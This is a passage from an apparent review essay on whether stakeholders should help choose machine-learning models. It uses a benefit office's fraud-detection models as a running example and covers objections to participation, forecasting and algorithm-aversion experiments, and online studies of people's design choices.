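A better reply is that, although the power to investigate is old, replacing Model A with Model B still triples the number of blameless applicants under investigation, without any change in the law. Wielinga and Buijsman argue more generally that laws leave many such choices open. For example, a legislature that permits generative AI only if it watermarks its output has not thereby decided that companies may replace their translators with such systems. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that where a democratically legitimate law does settle a question, nobody needs to organise further participation,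 at least in principle, unless the legislators took too little account of the groups affected.

Himmelreich could agree with much of this. The paper doesn't defend the status quo, and ends by proposing to make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic instead of adding participants. In the benefit office's case, the city council could set r, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, at a public meeting and answer for it at the next election. Writers who are more favorable to participation sometimes lean the same way. *Power to the People?* (2022) treats some decisions as better left to democratic institutions and the law, and notes that the coercive enforcement of law needs stronger validation than participation offers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes indirect democratic oversight because direct participation could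 be expensive, inefficient and burdensome for citizens. Since welfare investigations are coercive, the council is a serious alternative to a panel of applicants.

Relying on the council is less of an alternative to involving stakeholders if the council is never told that there was a choice between two models. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that using existing structures takes little new infrastructure, but that the work can get stuck in existing political disputes and cannot reach beyond the borders of democratic societies. A bank choosing a credit model answers to regulators rather than a council, and their rules may not cover how many reliable borrowers it can turn away to avoid one default.

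Himmelreich argues that the most marginalised people lack the time, money and connections that participation requires, so the process is likely to favour those who are better off. Paying participants would help. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, that spending should depend on the level of risk, and that the cost of consultation should be compared with the cost of a harmful system. A panel of twelve people meeting for two eight-hour days would take 192 hours. If an investigation takes four hours of staff time, the extra false alarms from Model B take 360 hours for every 1,000 applications. An office that handles many thousands of applications could therefore afford a panel, though perhaps a small one could not. Payment would not remove every barrier, however. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that some people on unemployment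 benefits are unable to work and so may be unable to take part, and that someone will have to represent their interests in another way.

Wielinga and Buijsman also reject the claim that participation is the wrong response to injustice. They expect effective representation of oppressed groups to help with problems such as discriminatory hiring software, but accept that there may be better remedies. How much participation helps depends largely on where the injustice comes from. If past scrutiny of one group has skewed the office's records, a vote between two models trained on those records will not correct them. A panel member who knows about the past investigations might at least get someone to check the records.

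### Competence, responsibility and self-interest

The most common objection is that people without training will choose badly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls this the technocratic critique, and replies that many decisions about AI involve values and that citizens' assemblies have reached informed decisions on similarly complex problems. The objection is right about some questions, such as whether the test cases overlap with the training examples. But training in machine learning does not teach anyone how bad a needless home visit is, and a person who has been through one may know more about it than the data scientist.

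In *How to really democratize AI*, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann grants that democracies often decide slowly and sometimes ignore experts, but considers control by corporate boards and technical elites worse. That comparison is more persuasive when applied to a few very powerful companies than to a city office overseen by an elected council.

Even a value judgement requires some understanding of the facts. To weigh Model A against Model B, a panel has to understand that 15% of 900 people is far more people than 15% of 100. Only experiments can show how well people without training do this. Letting specialists draw up the shortlist limits the harm a confused panel could do, since it could choose only among models that work acceptably.

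Another worry is that shared decisions blur responsibility. Suppose a panel of applicants picks Model B, and an investigator then spends weeks investigating a blameless family. The office can blame the panel, but the panel's members hold no official post, so nobody can dismiss them or vote them out, and the family may have nobody to complain to.

The office can avoid much of this by staying legally responsible for the system and recording who decided what. A surgeon must still operate competently when the patient has chosen between two operations. Similarly, a panel could be accountable for its view of how bad a miss is, and the specialists for the error rates they reported. That might be clearer than the usual arrangement, in which a software default sets r to 1 and nobody remembers choosing that value. But this works better for consultation than for a binding vote, because an office that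 has to adopt a model against its own judgement could fairly object to taking all the blame.

Participants may also favour people like themselves. In the earlier example with two groups of applicants, choosing equally reliable flags over equal error rates moved 15 needless investigations from group Y to group X. A panel with mostly group Y members could choose equally reliable flags out of self-interest and present the choice as fair.

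The make-up of the panel can decide the result even if everyone is sincere. Suppose applicants think a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and taxpayers think it is ten times as bad. If model A is better whenever a miss is less than six times as bad, applicants favour A and taxpayers favour B. On a panel of thirteen that decides by majority, whichever group has seven members gets the model it favours, so whoever selects the panel largely determines the choice of model. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, the people who ran a project usually decided who counted as a stakeholder.

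Specialists and managers have interests too, so leaving the decision to them doesn't prevent self-serving choices. Discrimination law can rule out some of these choices, whoever makes them. Wielinga and Buijsman doubt that majority votes protect minorities, and want guaranteed representation for the groups most at risk of oppression.

Defining a representative panel is harder. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, show that "representative" can mean, among other things, matching the population's proportions or being more generally inclusive. Drawing names at random stops the organisers from picking people they like, but a small panel can miss whole groups. If one applicant in ten is disabled, a random panel of twelve has about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of including no disabled people. The office can instead use stratified sampling, dividing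 applicants into groups and drawing at random within each, but then someone has to choose the groups.

A panel may not need to resemble the population. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) review ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design procedures for public participation. They question several of the projects' shared assumptions, including that the participating public should be representative. If the panel's job is to find out how an investigation affects people, the office should invite people who have been through one. Taxpayers also have a good claim to take part if the panel's job is to set r for the whole city.

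### Unpaid work and decisions already made

Some critics of participation want to protect stakeholders. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They point out that machine learning already depends on a great deal of work that is rarely called participation, such as when people label images for training data or web users sort photographs to prove that they are human. People do much of this work without consenting to it or being paid.

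Formal consultation can be empty too. Sloane and colleagues note that when a city requires developers to hold workshops before it will issue a permit, the experts may hold the workshops and ignore what people say. For the benefit office, a panel that met after the manager had signed the contract for Model B would be worse than no panel, because the office could later tell applicants that people like them had agreed.

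A sincere invitation can also be unfair, because the people whom a system has served badly then have to do the work of repairing it. Wielinga and Buijsman liken this to expecting wheelchair users to devote themselves to becoming architects so that buildings will be accessible, a comparison they take from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus. Applicants may also not feel free to refuse an invitation from the office that decides on their benefits.

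Sloane and colleagues think organisations can keep consulting people, but should let them give or refuse consent, pay them for their work and design each consultation for its setting. They also describe a more ambitious option, a long-term partnership that benefits both sides, but doubt that companies selling the same product everywhere can manage it. These proposals answer the objection where an organisation has the money and the will to follow them, but an organisation with neither would do better to decide openly by itself.

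Maas and Moreno Inglés think the law has to require participation because good will is too weak a basis for it. They criticise the European Union's AI Act, as it stood in 2024, for leaving too much to the companies. One recital says providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and another says those who deploy a high-risk system could involve them "where appropriate". Maas and Moreno Inglés do not want the law to fix the number or type of stakeholders, because hospitals, for example, differ too much. They suggest that it require an independent person trained in stakeholder involvement to join each design process. This person would recommend whom to invite and check how the developers used the participants' input, and participants could contest that use.

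### A say over the model in particular

The objections so far apply to almost anything an office might ask the public about. Someone could reject them all and still think the choice of model is a poor place for stakeholders to have a say.

One reason is that people can choose only from a fixed list of options. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines how San Francisco assigns children to public schools. From 2011, families could rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to schools to satisfy those rankings as far as possible. The district hoped this would bring more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but in 2018 it voted to replace the system.

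Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and analysed the district's policy documents. Some families did not have the time needed to research schools. Parents relied on their social circles for advice, and well-off white parents said that their peers strongly preferred a few schools. Families without a car could not realistically choose a distant school, because there were too few bus routes. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but parents cannot express that by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

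The same thing could happen with a shortlist. An applicant who must choose between Model A and Model B cannot propose that the office send a reminder about missing documents before starting an investigation. The office would count that applicant as supporting whichever model they disliked less.

The comparison is limited because the San Francisco system matched preferences using fixed rules, not machine learning. It also divided scarce places among the families doing the ranking, whereas a benefit office chooses one model for everybody. Robertson and Salehi still think that collecting preferences can build trust when participants have roughly equal power and resources. They suggest letting people weigh the factors behind a choice, comment on the system's settings and deliberate together. An office could adapt this by asking applicants what matters to them before specialists train the candidate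 models, and by including "neither model" among the options. Voting adds another difficulty because different ways of counting the same votes can produce different winners.

A more radical objection is that the model is the wrong thing to discuss. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that most participatory projects treat AI as a given and ask people for small improvements. It argues that participation should begin before anyone develops or deploys a system, and should include setting the agenda. Moats and Ganguly likewise question whether participation should always be about a single model. If applicants would rather have more reviewers and no model, a debate about logistic regression and random forests wastes their time and may make it look as if they approved the project.

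This is a strong argument for involving people earlier, but a weaker one for excluding them later. Even after a council has decided to use a model, the choice between A and B matters to innocent applicants. People may also be unable to judge a proposal in the abstract. They could support a fraud model in principle, then turn against it when they learn that the best candidate wrongly flags 45 people to find 70. A veto over the whole shortlist would let them act on what they had learned.

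Stakeholders can compare models without discussing algorithms by name. For example, they can compare whom each model flags, what it costs and whether a caseworker can explain its results.

### Dividing the work between stakeholders and specialists

Many of these arguments point towards a compromise in which stakeholders decide what the model should achieve and specialists decide how. *The urban right to AI* proposes this for AI systems in public spaces. Residents would set objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, but not technical parameters, and experts would work within those limits. In the benefit office, a panel might decide that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and that every flag must come with a reason. Specialists would then look for the best model that meets those terms.

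The division answers part of the competence objection, because people are asked mainly about things they can judge. It also reduces the unpaid work. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend focusing more on the governance of AI than on its design, because in governance people gain more control for less work and are more likely to be working for their own ends.

Someone still has to turn the panel's wishes into numbers. Delgado and colleagues report the criticism that researchers who poll stakeholders and combine their preferences keep the power to translate those preferences into design decisions. Suppose the panel asks the office to treat groups X and Y equally. A specialist could in good faith take this to mean equal error rates or equally reliable flags, and the panel might never find out that there had been a choice.

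Stakeholders also cannot always finish setting goals before specialists start working out how to meet them. A panel may set limits on two kinds of error that no candidate model can meet together, and learn of the conflict only after specialists have trained some models and reported the results. The panel then has to decide which limit to relax, which is again a question about values.

Both difficulties are reasons to check the translation with the stakeholders. Specialists can show the panel how each reading of its request would affect each group, in numbers of people, and let the panel correct them. Robertson and Salehi describe a similar case in San Francisco, where in 2014 a doctoral student showed officials simulations of changing the order of the school district's priority categories. The simulations indicated that access to education would become less equal, and they influenced the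 officials to reject a plan to give local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods. Robertson and Salehi think that families would need better tools and accessible information to do what the officials did.

A panel that checks the translation still depends on specialists to tell it which interpretations are possible, so an independent adviser would be useful here too. Some of what people say will not translate into a property of a model. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that even enforceable participation can stay within the categories that an institution knows how to audit. The benefit office can write a limit on false positives into its specification, but if applicants say that the investigators treat them like criminals, no choice of model will fix that. The complaint has to reach someone who manages the investigators.

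## Controlled experiments: do people choose models well, and does choosing make them use the model?

If involving stakeholders is meant to improve outcomes, they should either choose well from a shortlist or become more willing to use the model they chose. One can happen without the other, since a caseworker might choose badly and then use the model eagerly. Researchers have tested both, mostly with small prediction tasks that have a right answer.

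### Picking a forecasting model by eye

Companies that forecast monthly demand must choose a model for each product, and most of the leading forecasting software lets a person overrule the automatic choice. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models*, ran what they believe was the first test of how well people choose these models. They took 32 real monthly series, each six years long, fitted four models to the first five years and hid the last year.

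All four models use exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values and gives recent months the most weight. The simplest one projects a flat line. The others add a pattern that repeats every year, a trend that gradually levels off, or both.

The 693 people who finished the task were assigned at random to one of two methods. One group of 341 looked at graphs of the four models' forecasts and picked a model. The other 352 ticked boxes to say whether the series had a trend and whether it had a seasonal pattern, and the software applied the model that matched. The 20 best performers won £50 each.

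Their opponent was an automatic rule, Akaike's information criterion (AIC). If a model has k adjustable numbers, and L is the likelihood of the past data under the fitted model, then

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

and the rule picks the model with the lowest value. A model that fits the past better has a higher L, but each extra adjustable number costs 2 points. Suppose a flat model has k = 3 and ln L = −200, and a seasonal one has k = 15 and ln L = −192. Their AIC values are 406 and 414, so the rule picks the flat model although the seasonal one fits better. The penalty guards against models that fit the past closely but predict badly.

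Petropoulos and colleagues scored every choice on the hidden year with three measures, and on each of them a score closer to zero is better. In the mean percentage error, forecasts that are too high cancel those that are too low, so it measures bias. A negative value means forecasts were too high on average. The mean absolute percentage error counts the size of each miss regardless of direction. The mean absolute scaled error divides the average miss by the average month-to-month change in the past data, which makes series of different sizes comparable.

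| How the forecast was chosen | Mean percentage error | Mean absolute percentage error | Mean absolute scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model picked at random | −2.91 | 24.52 | 1.104 |
| Automatic choice by AIC | −5.93 | 24.59 | 0.971 |
| A person picks a model | −1.52 | 23.48 | 1.031 |
| A person identifies trend and seasonality | −2.45 | 23.30 | 0.982 |
| Average of all four models | −2.90 | 21.96 | 0.985 |
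| Average of AIC's model and one person's | −3.96 | 22.93 | 0.930 |
| Five people's choices combined | −2.43 | 21.68 | 0.903 |

Whether people chose better than AIC depended on the error measure. On the two percentage measures, people did better whichever method they used. On the scaled error, those who identified trend and seasonality roughly matched AIC, and those who picked a model directly did worse. Percentage measures penalize forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low, and the models AIC chose tended to forecast too high, which may explain part of the difference.

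Beating AIC on the absolute percentage error was also not much of an achievement, because a random pick did just as well as people's choices. The researchers picked the 32 series so that AIC found the best model for half of them. It does so for only 36% of the 1,428 monthly series in the collection they drew on, so they had not chosen the series to make AIC look bad.

People's clearest advantage was that, with either method, they picked the worst of the four models significantly less often than AIC did. AIC depends only on how a model fits past data, while a person can see on a graph that a forecast is heading somewhere implausible. AIC also chose a model without a trend for 25 of the 32 series, although such a model was best for only 18. People divided their choices more evenly. Avoiding the worst model is a useful skill on a panel with a veto, though specialists should already have removed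 the worst models from a shortlist.

Identifying trend and seasonality resembles the compromise in which stakeholders say what properties a model must have and specialists find one that fits. The average member of the group given this task scored as well as someone at the 75th percentile of the group that picked models directly. But the task involved questions of fact, such as whether sales rise every December, and no participant had to judge how bad a mistake would be.

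The 693 participants, who included 487 students and 90 forecasting practitioners, were also not ordinary members of the public. The practitioners did better than the students only on the scaled error when they identified trend and seasonality. Most of the variation in that error came from differences between series, and very little came from differences between people. Professional experience therefore seems to matter little in this task, but the result may not extend to people who have never studied a graph of monthly sales.

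### Combining several people's choices

Averaging the forecasts from the model AIC selected and the model a participant chose worked better than relying on AIC alone. The average was less biased in 86% of cases, had a lower absolute percentage error in 99% and had a lower scaled error in 90%. Averaging also narrowed the gap between participants who chose well and those who chose badly.

Petropoulos and colleagues then drew random groups of up to 25 participants and weighted each model by its share of the group's votes. If three people in a group of five chose the seasonal model and two chose the flat one, the group's forecast was 60% of the seasonal model's forecast plus 40% of the flat model's. Groups of five nearly always beat AIC on all three measures, and increasing the group size beyond 20 brought no further improvement.

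Some of this improvement comes from averaging rather than judgement. A plain average of all four models, which requires no choice, had a lower absolute percentage error than the average of AIC's model and one person's, and came close to the groups of five. On the scaled error, though, the groups of five were clearly better than the plain average (0.903 against 0.985), so their votes contained information about which models suited which series.

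A panel at the benefit office would more likely have to choose one model. When the researchers used only the model with the most votes, the forecasts were less accurate than those from the weighted blend, and their quality varied a lot between groups, even large ones. On average, this method still beat AIC. The office could blend Model A and Model B by averaging their risk scores, but caseworkers would then lose the benefit of Model A's readable weights.

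Asking five people about each forecast is expensive for a retailer that needs millions of forecasts, and Petropoulos and colleagues recommend this only for products that are important and hard to predict. The cost matters less to an office that chooses one model and keeps it for years.

Follow-up work suggests that a computer can imitate at least some of what people do well. In 2023, *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* proposed an automatic criterion that assesses a model's forecasts before the actual values are known, as people do when they look at a graph. Tests on many series indicated that choosing models this way can improve accuracy. Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025), in *Judgmental selection of parameters for simple forecasting models*, then studied people choosing a model's settings. If software can learn to reject implausible forecasts, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to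 involve people, but the argument that the choice requires value judgements is unaffected.

### Specialists disagree too

Chen and Cummings (2023), in *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*, examined whether people with technical training agree on the best model when they see the same figures. They asked 33 people with machine-learning experience to pick the best model from each of three sets of candidates. Twenty-seven of the participants were students in computer science or related fields, and six were professionals in technical jobs.

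The candidates were hidden Markov models, which explain a sequence of observed actions by supposing that the actor moves between unobserved states. The modeller has to choose the number of states, which here ranged from 2 to 20. The data were records of people playing a computer game, although the participants did not know this. They saw which model scored best on each of seven information criteria and how well the leading candidates performed in cross-validation.

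In one scenario, the same model had the most consistent results and the best worst case, and 31 of the 33 participants chose it. In the other two, different models scored best on different cross-validation measures, and the participants' choices were split. With the smallest dataset, a nine-state model scored best on AIC, while a two-state model scored best on a criterion with a heavier penalty for complexity. Thirteen people chose the two-state model, some because they preferred simple models. Others avoided it because it was the simplest possible option, and one wrote that explaining everything with two variables "sounds dangerous".

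The study shows that specialists with the same evidence can disagree because they value simplicity, consistency and fit differently. It cannot show who chose well, because nobody knows the true number of states in a player's mind. Ten of the 33 participants said they wanted more context, such as what the model was for. An applicant or a caseworker could supply some of that context.

### Algorithm aversion and control over the output

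Even a well-chosen model has little effect if the staff ignore it, as caseworkers largely did with the profiling tool in the Swiss employment offices. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm that predicts better than a person. In five studies, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less likely to choose it over an inferior human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing the same mistake.

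The reluctance is not universal. In the same research, most people who had not seen the algorithm perform chose to use it. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports three experiments with 841 people, notes that researchers now dispute whether people hesitate by default. In the experiments in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025), people's choices depended partly on how the forecasts were labelled.

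A review of forecasting software, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), lists a perceived lack of control among five causes of the aversion. People can be given two kinds of control. Outcome control is a say in how people use a model's individual predictions, such as permission to alter them. Process control is a say in how the model is built, including the choice of algorithm.

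Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested outcome control in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict 20 real high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. The participants could use a statistical model, and the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus, up to $5.

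Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they would have to accept its forecasts unchanged. In a second group, who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a third, who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

The researchers then varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts in an online experiment with 816 people. When people could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. That share was 71% when they could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5 and 68% for up to 2. People seemed to want some control but to care little how much, at least within this range. In both experiments, those who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors on average than those who could not, because more of them used the model, not because they were better forecasters.

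In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, then chose a method for ten more. An earlier draft of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that 30% of those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round chose to use them unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. Being able to adjust the forecasts at first apparently made people more willing to give up that control later.

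### Choosing the algorithm

Process control, in which people influence how the model is trained, is closer to model selection than outcome control is. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated an earlier test of outcome control and added conditions with process control. Choosing the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but choosing which facts the model took into account did not. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one.

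This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that people accept a model more readily when they have helped select it. Two kinds of control worked no better than one, which fits the earlier finding that a little control does as much as a lot. But if any sense of control were enough, changing the inputs should have helped too. Perhaps people think the algorithm makes the decision and the inputs are a detail, or perhaps the input choices they were offered did not seem to matter.

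Cheng and Chouldechova's one positive result for choosing the algorithm is suggestive at best and needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because their studies only partly confirmed even the earlier findings on outcome control. They recruited people through two online marketplaces for paid tasks, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In a workshop version of the research, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), they discuss the difficulty of replicating such studies with crowdworkers and conclude that involving users does not always make them rely on a model more.

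Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) have since replicated the effect of outcome control again in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people recruited through Prolific to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model's average error was about 80 bicycles. Of the participants who could not change its predictions, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The difference of 23 percentage points is almost the same as in the online experiment with test scores.

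### Showing people how the model works

Making models interpretable is another common proposal for getting people to accept them, and a stakeholder panel might well demand it. Bohlen and colleagues showed half of their participants curves of how each fact, such as temperature or the time of day, changed the prediction. The explainable boosting machine produces the same kind of curves. Among people who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't see them.

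That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 97 people in one group and 83 in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points in favour of hiding the curves to 18 points in favour of showing them. Participants who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that confirming an effect that small would take nearly 1,300 people. They suggest that some participants may have glanced at the curves without working out what they meant.

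Larger studies have not found a dependable benefit either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people, comparing models that made the same predictions but were presented differently. According to Bohlen and colleagues' summary, people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, interpretable model than one whose workings they could not see.

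In a real workplace, interpretability seems even to have reduced acceptance. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, which owns several fashion brands, where staff decided how many items to send to each shop. Staff were more averse to recommendations from a model they could interpret than to those from one they could not, possibly because people who can see how a model works can also find things in it to disagree with.

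Interpretability still matters to a benefit office because the office owes applicants a reason for an investigation, whether or not that reason makes caseworkers like the software more. But given this evidence, the office should not expect staff to accept Model A just because they can read its weights.

### Why more use does not mean a better model

Suppose a share u of people use a model whose average error is m, and the rest rely on their own judgement, with an average error of h. The average error over everyone is then

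u × m + (1 − u) × h.

Raising the share of people who use the model (u) lowers the average error only if the model's error (m) is smaller than that of people working alone (h). In the second round of the third test-score experiment, people who used the model unaltered were wrong by 18.2 percentiles on average, and people who worked alone by 24.5. If those figures held for everyone, raising the share of users from 47% to 70% would cut the average error from about 21.5 to 20.1 percentiles without making the model more accurate.

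Now suppose that people choose the model and 70% of them use it as a result, but the model they choose has an error of 21. The average error is then about 22, which is worse than when 47% use the better model. The two averages are equal when the chosen model's error is about 20.3, so an organisation could accept a model up to two percentiles less accurate and still reduce the average error, as long as choosing really does raise use by that much. A study that reports increased use but gives no accuracy figures cannot show whether participation reduced the average error.

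In an extra experiment in the earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. When people could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, the share who chose the model rose from 47% to 77%, but this group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Those who used the model often made its forecasts worse with large changes, and those who turned it down forecast particularly badly. People who could move every forecast by at most 5 ranks chose the model about as often and forecast somewhat better.

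The bicycle experiment had a similar result. Participants who could change the predictions without limit were off by 100 bicycles on average, compared with about 80 for the model. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Sele and Chugunova on this trade-off, subtitled *Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy of automated decision-making*.

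Sometimes people are right not to use a model. Caseworkers who followed every Model B flag would investigate 135 blameless applicants. The office needs caseworkers who follow the correct flags and question the wrong ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues name this as one of the intended effects of interpretable models. An experiment that measures only how often people choose a model would count caseworkers' justified doubts as aversion.

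An office could also use these findings to win acceptance without giving up any power. Letting people move a forecast by 2 percentiles made them almost as willing to use the model as letting them move it by 10, although the smaller adjustment could hardly change the outcome. An office could likewise let caseworkers choose between two nearly identical algorithms and get the same goodwill as from a real choice.

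### What low-stakes tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments risked only a small bonus, at most 50 cents in the online test-score experiment with 816 people. None of them could lose benefits or be investigated because of a bad forecast. When the consequences are that serious, people might think harder or trust a model less, but we can't tell which from the laboratory results.

The researchers also decided in advance what counted as a good answer. A forecast that was 10 percentiles too high counted against a participant as much as one that was 10 too low, so participants didn't have to decide which kind of mistake was worse. The choice between Models A and B depends mainly on that decision. Studies that ask people which mistakes they would rather accept measure preferences, which have no correct answer, rather than the skill these experiments tested.

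In the test-score and bicycle tasks, participants had the same facts as the model and no others, but caseworkers often know things that are not in the records. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies which found that experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced errors, while small ones did not help. Laboratory results may therefore understate what well-informed staff can add. They may also overstate how well people would choose in practice, because participants only had to compare four lines on a graph or decide whether to use a single model. Comparing error rates, costs and the treatment of different groups all at once is harder.

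Most of the experiments lasted a single session, and each participant decided alone. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the effect of choosing an algorithm lasts through a year of false alarms, or whether it extends to colleagues who did not help choose it. In Cheng and Chouldechova's studies, the people who chose the algorithm also decided whether to use it. If three caseworkers choose a model for an office of sixty, the other fifty-seven have no control over which model they get.

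Willingness to use a model concerns only caseworkers, because applicants do not use the benefit office's model and cannot decline it. Greater use by caseworkers therefore benefits applicants only if the model treats them better than the caseworkers would have done without it. To test whether applicants choose well for themselves, an experiment would have to let them set r, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, and then check whether they picked the best model for that value.

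## What people choose when they are asked: online studies and citizens' juries

Some questions about a model have no correct answer, such as how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, or how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. Researchers have studied people's views on these questions using online questionnaires, experiments that infer values from repeated choices, and citizens' juries, in which a small, demographically balanced group hears witnesses for several days, deliberates and votes. The methods differ in how long people have to think and how much of the answer the organisers fix beforehand.

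### Eight design decisions on a music website

Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked visitors to a citizen-science website how to build a model that predicts whether someone in the United States has public health insurance. Local governments could use such predictions to find people who need help getting insured. The website is about music, and most visitors came for a game of guessing whether AI had made a short piece of music. The questions about the model came after the game, and the researchers paid nobody to answer them. Of 1,403 sessions, 375 reached the end. The analysis covers the 517 people, from 69 countries, who reached at least the first decision.

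Participants made four decisions about the model itself. They chose which of nine racial and ethnic groups should be in the training data, whether the model should use race and sex, whether it should receive exact incomes or income bands, and how complex it should be. There are 511 ways to include at least one of the nine groups, so there are 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models. Participants made four more decisions about testing, including whose data to test the model on and which kind of mistake matters most.

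The researchers wanted to ask at least one question about the type of algorithm. While drafting it, they realised that explaining the differences between many types was too much for one study and might confuse people without training. They cut the question down to two options, a "simple, more understandable" model (logistic regression) and a "complex, more flexible" one (random forest), and told participants that it was fine not to know how either works.

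These are the same two algorithms as the benefit office's Models A and B, but the question gave no error figures. A participant who ticked "complex" was saying that, in general, flexibility is worth some loss of understanding. The same person might still choose Model A after learning that Model B triples the number of false alarms.

The most popular combination was to keep every group in the data, let the model use race and sex, leave incomes as they are and use the random forest. The same combination with incomes in bands of $10,000 was a close second. For testing, the most popular choices were to use data from the whole population and to compare every racial group with every other. Researchers often compare fewer racial groups. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies that used data from COMPAS, the system for predicting reoffending, 53 of which reduced race to two groups.

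For each question, fewer than 10% of participants said they did not understand it. Many more ticked nothing or preferred not to answer, and those who skipped one decision tended to skip them all. Simson and colleagues expected this, because the system was hypothetical and the participants had come to play a game. An office that sent such a questionnaire to its own applicants might get more answers, though applicants may worry about how the office will use their answers.

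### An even split and a troubling answer

In one question, participants voted on whether it was more important for the model to find as many uninsured people as possible (sensitivity) or to be right as often as possible when it labelled someone uninsured (precision). The votes split almost exactly in half.

If the even split reflects real disagreement, developers have no majority to follow, so Simson and colleagues analysed the models under both measures. But the split could also come from participants guessing. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not answer significantly differently from the rest, which is consistent with either explanation. The survey question asked which mistake matters more, but the researchers used the answers to decide how to measure gaps between racial groups. These are different questions, because a participant could care most about finding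 the uninsured and still want the model's labels to be equally reliable for every group.

The question about training data had a clearer result, with about half of the participants choosing the same one of 511 possible combinations of groups. The second most popular combination was to use only White people's data. Simson and colleagues call its popularity surprisingly high and think their introduction may have encouraged it by explaining that developers sometimes leave out small groups to protect privacy or make the data easier to analyse. "White" was also the first box on a list that everyone saw in the same order, so a participant who hurriedly ticked only the first box would have given the same answer as someone who wanted to exclude everybody else.

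A developer who followed the second most popular answer would build a model that had learned nothing about most minorities. Simson and colleagues included that answer as an option to see how people would respond to a bad practice, and they advise against offering it in a real project. Participants were also more likely to include a group if they belonged to it. The effect was small, but it supports the worry that a panel will look after people like its own members.

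### How good was the popular model?

Simson and colleagues then trained all 16,352 models. They scored each one for performance, using a measure that combines sensitivity and precision, and for fairness, using the largest gap between any two racial groups. The models that participants favoured were closer to the Pareto front than the full set was, and the most popular model was very close to it.

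Doing well in this comparison is easier than it looks. Only one of the 511 combinations keeps every group, so only 32 of the 16,352 models were trained on everyone's data. Anyone who chose to keep all the data had therefore ruled out 99.8% of the models, many of which no competent specialist would shortlist. The result shows that most participants rejected the bad practice of discarding data, much as people in the forecasting experiment were good at avoiding the worst model. It doesn't show whether they would choose well among the remaining 32, which is a harder question and closer to the one a stakeholder panel would face.

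### Working out what people value from their choices

People often find it hard to say how much a property matters to them, but easier to say which of two things they prefer. So in a discrete choice experiment, participants make a series of choices between alternatives, and researchers infer from those choices how much weight a person gives to each property.

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 online workers in the United States to choose twenty times between two job-matching models. Each question showed ten job applicants, with their race (Black or White), their expertise (high or low), whether an employer had hired them, and the predictions of two invented models. Both models were right about eight of the applicants and disagreed about the other two, so each choice depended on who those two were.

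To turn choices into weights, the method gives each model a score V. It multiplies the model's value on every metric by the weight that the person attaches to that metric, and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇.

The probability that the person picks model 1 over model 2 is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(V₁ − V₂))).

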